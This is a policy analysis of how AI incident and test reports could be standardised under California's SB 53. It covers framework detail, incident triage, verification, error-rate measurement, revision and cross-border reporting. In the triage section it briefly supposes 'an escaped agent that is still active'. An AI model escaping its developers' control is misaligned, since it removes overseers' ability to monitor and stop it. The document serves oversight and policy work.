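*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi wrote with Scott Singer and eleven others, is a guide to carrying out SB 53. It describes an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* presents this as a way to avoid both acting too early, which could entrench bad policies, and acting too late, which could leave society exposed. It argues that early choices about the level of detail in developers' frameworks and the triage of incident reports will shape California's policy for years. It also recommends that the state strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI and ensure that government gets enough information about serious incidents. One author now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, but both finished their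 work on the report before moving.

SB 53 gives developers a reason to leave detail out of their frameworks. A company that promises 200 hours of outside testing could face a penalty for stopping at 150, while one that promises "appropriate testing" runs little risk of one. The Future of Life Institute found that developers' frameworks had "weak teeth", and that some lacked numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits. A reporting standard would reduce this problem, because every developer would have to state how many hours of outside testing it had done, whatever it had promised.

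California's four fields provide little basis for deciding which reports need attention first. It would help to ask also whether the danger is continuing and whether other developers could have the same fault. An escaped agent that is still active needs a phone call the same day. A misconfigured test may no longer threaten the company that found it, but other companies may be using the same setup.

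Enforcement has a similar weakness. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

California may soon move closer to direct regulation. On 18 November, the Governor of California announced recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's development (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A state agency wrote the recommendations after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework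 as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

Somebody would still have to write the baseline standards. If the state started preparing a joint process in January, the first version would probably be ready in early 2028. Until then, legislators could require test reports to include a few plain fields.

Congress could block a state from requiring the standard. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years after enactment. Nobody has formally introduced the draft. A convener should still write a standard that any regulator could adopt, so that it remains usable if one state's law no longer applies.

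### Finding out whether it works

A convener needs to know how complete the reports are, whether readers agree about them, whether the reports change decisions, and how many errors outsiders find. It should also measure some older reports in the same way for comparison.

Counting completed fields is easy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored developers' frameworks on fixed criteria and gave its reasoning for all 780 pairs of developer and criterion. Reviewers could score reports the same way. They should count "not known" and "withheld" separately from real answers, since a developer could fill an entire form with those two entries.

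Incidents that nobody reported are harder to count. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that after OpenAI's break-in, developers quickly found similar incidents that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed. The method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have missed can be adapted to incidents. Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year, and independent researchers find ten, including four of the 20. The researchers have found a fifth of the reported incidents. If they are equally good at finding unreported ones, their ten are a fifth of all incidents, so the total is about 50 and developers have reported 40% of them. The true total is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents are easier for both groups to find.

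Agreement between readers can look better than it is. Suppose two officials each read the same 100 incident reports and mark ten as urgent, but only five of their choices match. They agree on 90 of the 100 reports, which sounds good. If they had picked their ten at random, however, they would have agreed on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

(90 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 0.44

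A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The convener should find the fields that the officials read differently and rewrite those.

To find out whether reports change decisions, officials could record their plans before opening a report and their decisions after reading it. A good report can confirm that a plan is sound, so an unchanged decision isn't necessarily a failure. But if 50 reports in a row change nothing, the convener should ask whether they arrive too late or omit what officials need. The convener could also track how many repairs a developer promised and how many it finished, since repairs count as decisions too.

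Outsiders need access to find errors in reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that a report's accuracy can be hard to confirm without seeing the internal models and the systems around them. In California, the checkers could come from SB 813, which became law on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). It sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which a legislative analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called "effectively super-auditors". If one of these organisations checked 30 randomly chosen reports and found no serious errors, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about one report in ten had a serious error. Checking only suspicious reports would catch more offenders but wouldn't give a reliable error rate for all reports. The number of known errors may well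 rise in the first year because somebody has started looking.

### Revising the text

Existing international standards are often abstract and do not keep up with AI, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025). A fixed yearly revision lets developers plan their software and staff time. But a flaw that turns up at a random point in the year then waits six months on average for a correction. The charter could therefore also list events that trigger an earlier review:

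- an incident that the form cannot describe
- a field that more than half of reports answer with "not known"
- repeated disagreement between readers about the same field
- a change in a law that uses the standard

Anyone should be able to propose a change to the standard, including people outside the drafting group. Each proposal should come with a real or invented report that the current wording handles badly. This would discourage large companies from flooding the group with preferences and give the drafters a test for the new wording. The regulator's staff could merge duplicates, and any two members from different interest categories could demand a vote on a proposal.

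In an emergency, the regulator could add a field immediately and let it lapse after six months unless the group approved it. Similarly, the White House budget office can give US agencies emergency approval for new questions for up to 180 days.

Revising the standard doesn't automatically change the laws that refer to it. US federal regulations, for instance, incorporate one approved edition of an outside text, so an agency has to amend its rule before a newer edition applies. Developers could face one version in a regulation and another on the convener's website. The convener should give each edition a number, a date and a list of changes, and warn agencies well before publishing it. Developers need to keep similar records for their own documents. *Silent Revision* (2026) is about undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks.

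### One report for several governments

A developer that operates worldwide would rather write one report than a separate one for each jurisdiction. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, offers a single format for reports on models that a company's staff use before release, designed to satisfy SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code. The developer writes a report whenever it puts a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use, and argues in it that this use is safe. Regulators receive some details, such as signs of insider threats, that the public summary leaves out.

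Incident and test reports could work in the same way, with a common core and a short annex for each government's legal questions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that state and international rules take similar approaches to governing frontier AI but differ in what they cover, so most of the differences would belong in the annexes. The developer would file by the earliest deadline and send updates later. If a thief's use of stolen model weights led to a death, New York would require a report within 72 hours, the EU within five days and California within 15 days. One report within 72 hours would meet all three deadlines, provided nobody else was in imminent danger.

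Governments can share a reporting form more easily than they can accept each other's rules. California's equivalence rule covers only federal texts, so the Office of Emergency Services can't use it to designate the EU code. But the office can accept a document written for the EU, without a treaty or new law, if that document contains everything SB 53 requires. Agreement should be easiest among American states. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and others writing for Carnegie.

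Many other governments have no reporting duty that a foreign report could satisfy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 105 records on serious incident reporting, of which 27 were provisions that required or recommended it and 78 showed no rule. Across all the areas the study mapped, Australia had 45 AI provisions and the UK had 44, but each had only two on serious incidents. Governments without such a duty could ask developers for a copy of any report submitted to California or the EU.

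Developers would agree more readily if the copy stayed confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but another government might have to release the same document to a journalist. If every recipient gets an identical report, a cautious developer will include only what it is willing to have the least protective government release. Governments could exchange the common core freely and leave the sensitive annexes with regulators that can keep them confidential.
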